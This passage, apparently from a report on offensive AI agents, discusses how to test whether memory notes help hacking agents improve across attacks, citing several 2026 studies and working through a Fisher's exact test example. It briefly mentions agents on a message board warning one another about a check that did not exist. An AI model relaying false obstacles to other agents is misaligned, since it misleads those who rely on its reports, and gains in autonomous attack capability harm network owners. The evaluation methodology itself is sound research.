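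Running an attack tool with and without a memory shows whether the memory helps, but some memories last for only one attack. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) gave two hacking systems extra notes about what they had already explored. The notes started empty in every trial, so the experiment tested memory within a single trial. The notes did not improve either system's results, and they nearly tripled the older system's reasoning time per step. The newer system solved all three target machines, which left little room for improvement. On the machines the older system failed to solve, it usually still had the information it needed but didn't turn it into a plan.

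*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that an agent did better with a memory that kept track of passwords and other findings during a long attack. The memory raised the agent's score on one set of tasks from 77 to 85. This is useful to an attacker, but it is again an improvement within one attack. Memory also helped agents in He and colleagues' study, but for a quite different reason.

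Even when notes from earlier tasks help, the lessons in them may not be the cause. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that do research tasks, tested this by giving some agents notes from earlier tasks in the same field, some notes from an unrelated field, and some no notes. For two of the models, relevant and irrelevant notes brought similar gains over having no notes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant notes led to worse results than irrelevant ones. Perhaps any notes encourage an agent to work more carefully. Without the group that received irrelevant notes, the gains would have seemed to come from the lessons.

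Some agents in that study also relied too heavily on an old lesson. The agents on OpenAI's message board made a similar mistake when they warned one another about a check that did not exist.

*PRECEPT* (2026), a study of agents that write secure code, tests separately whether lessons survive into later sessions, whether they help with unfamiliar kinds of task, and whether the agent keeps improving. The skills stored on the attacker knaithe's server are relevant only to whether lessons survive.

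Finally, agents' results vary when they repeat the same task, as they did on AgentCyberRange. Liu and colleagues reset the tasks between runs to make each run independent. That is the right choice for measuring a fixed agent, but it prevents the test from detecting any learning between runs. To measure learning, researchers would have to repeat the whole sequence of tasks several times, starting each sequence with an empty memory.

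### From 3 successes to 9

A hypothetical example shows how much data such a test needs. Suppose an agent attacks 30 simulated networks and breaks into 3. It saves notes on what happened, then attacks 30 new networks and breaks into 9. Its success rate has tripled, from 10% to 30%.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small groups, can show how surprising this is. There were 12 successes on 60 networks. If the agent had learned nothing and the two groups of networks were equally hard, those 12 successes would be spread over the two rounds at random. The probability that exactly 3 of them fall in the first round is

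P(3) = C(30, 3) × C(30, 9) / C(60, 12) ≈ 0.042

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the probabilities of 2, 1 and 0 successes in the first round gives about 0.052. A difference this large in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the two-sided probability, or p-value, is about 0.10.

An agent that had learned nothing would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Researchers often require a p-value below 0.05, which would have taken 11 successes in the second round. The experiment was too small to show whether the agent had learned. With the same success rates on twice as many networks, 6 of 60 and then 18 of 60, the p-value would be about 0.01.

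Attacking each of the original 60 networks three times would help less than adding new networks. An agent that breaks into a network once will probably break into it again, so the 180 results would not be independent.

A low p-value would also not show what caused the improvement. If the developer updated the model between the two rounds, the agent might break into 20 of the 30 new networks without using its notes. To check whether the notes helped, the researchers would need to run a copy of the updated agent, with its memory wiped, on the same 30 networks. If that copy broke into 19 of them, the notes would have made little difference.
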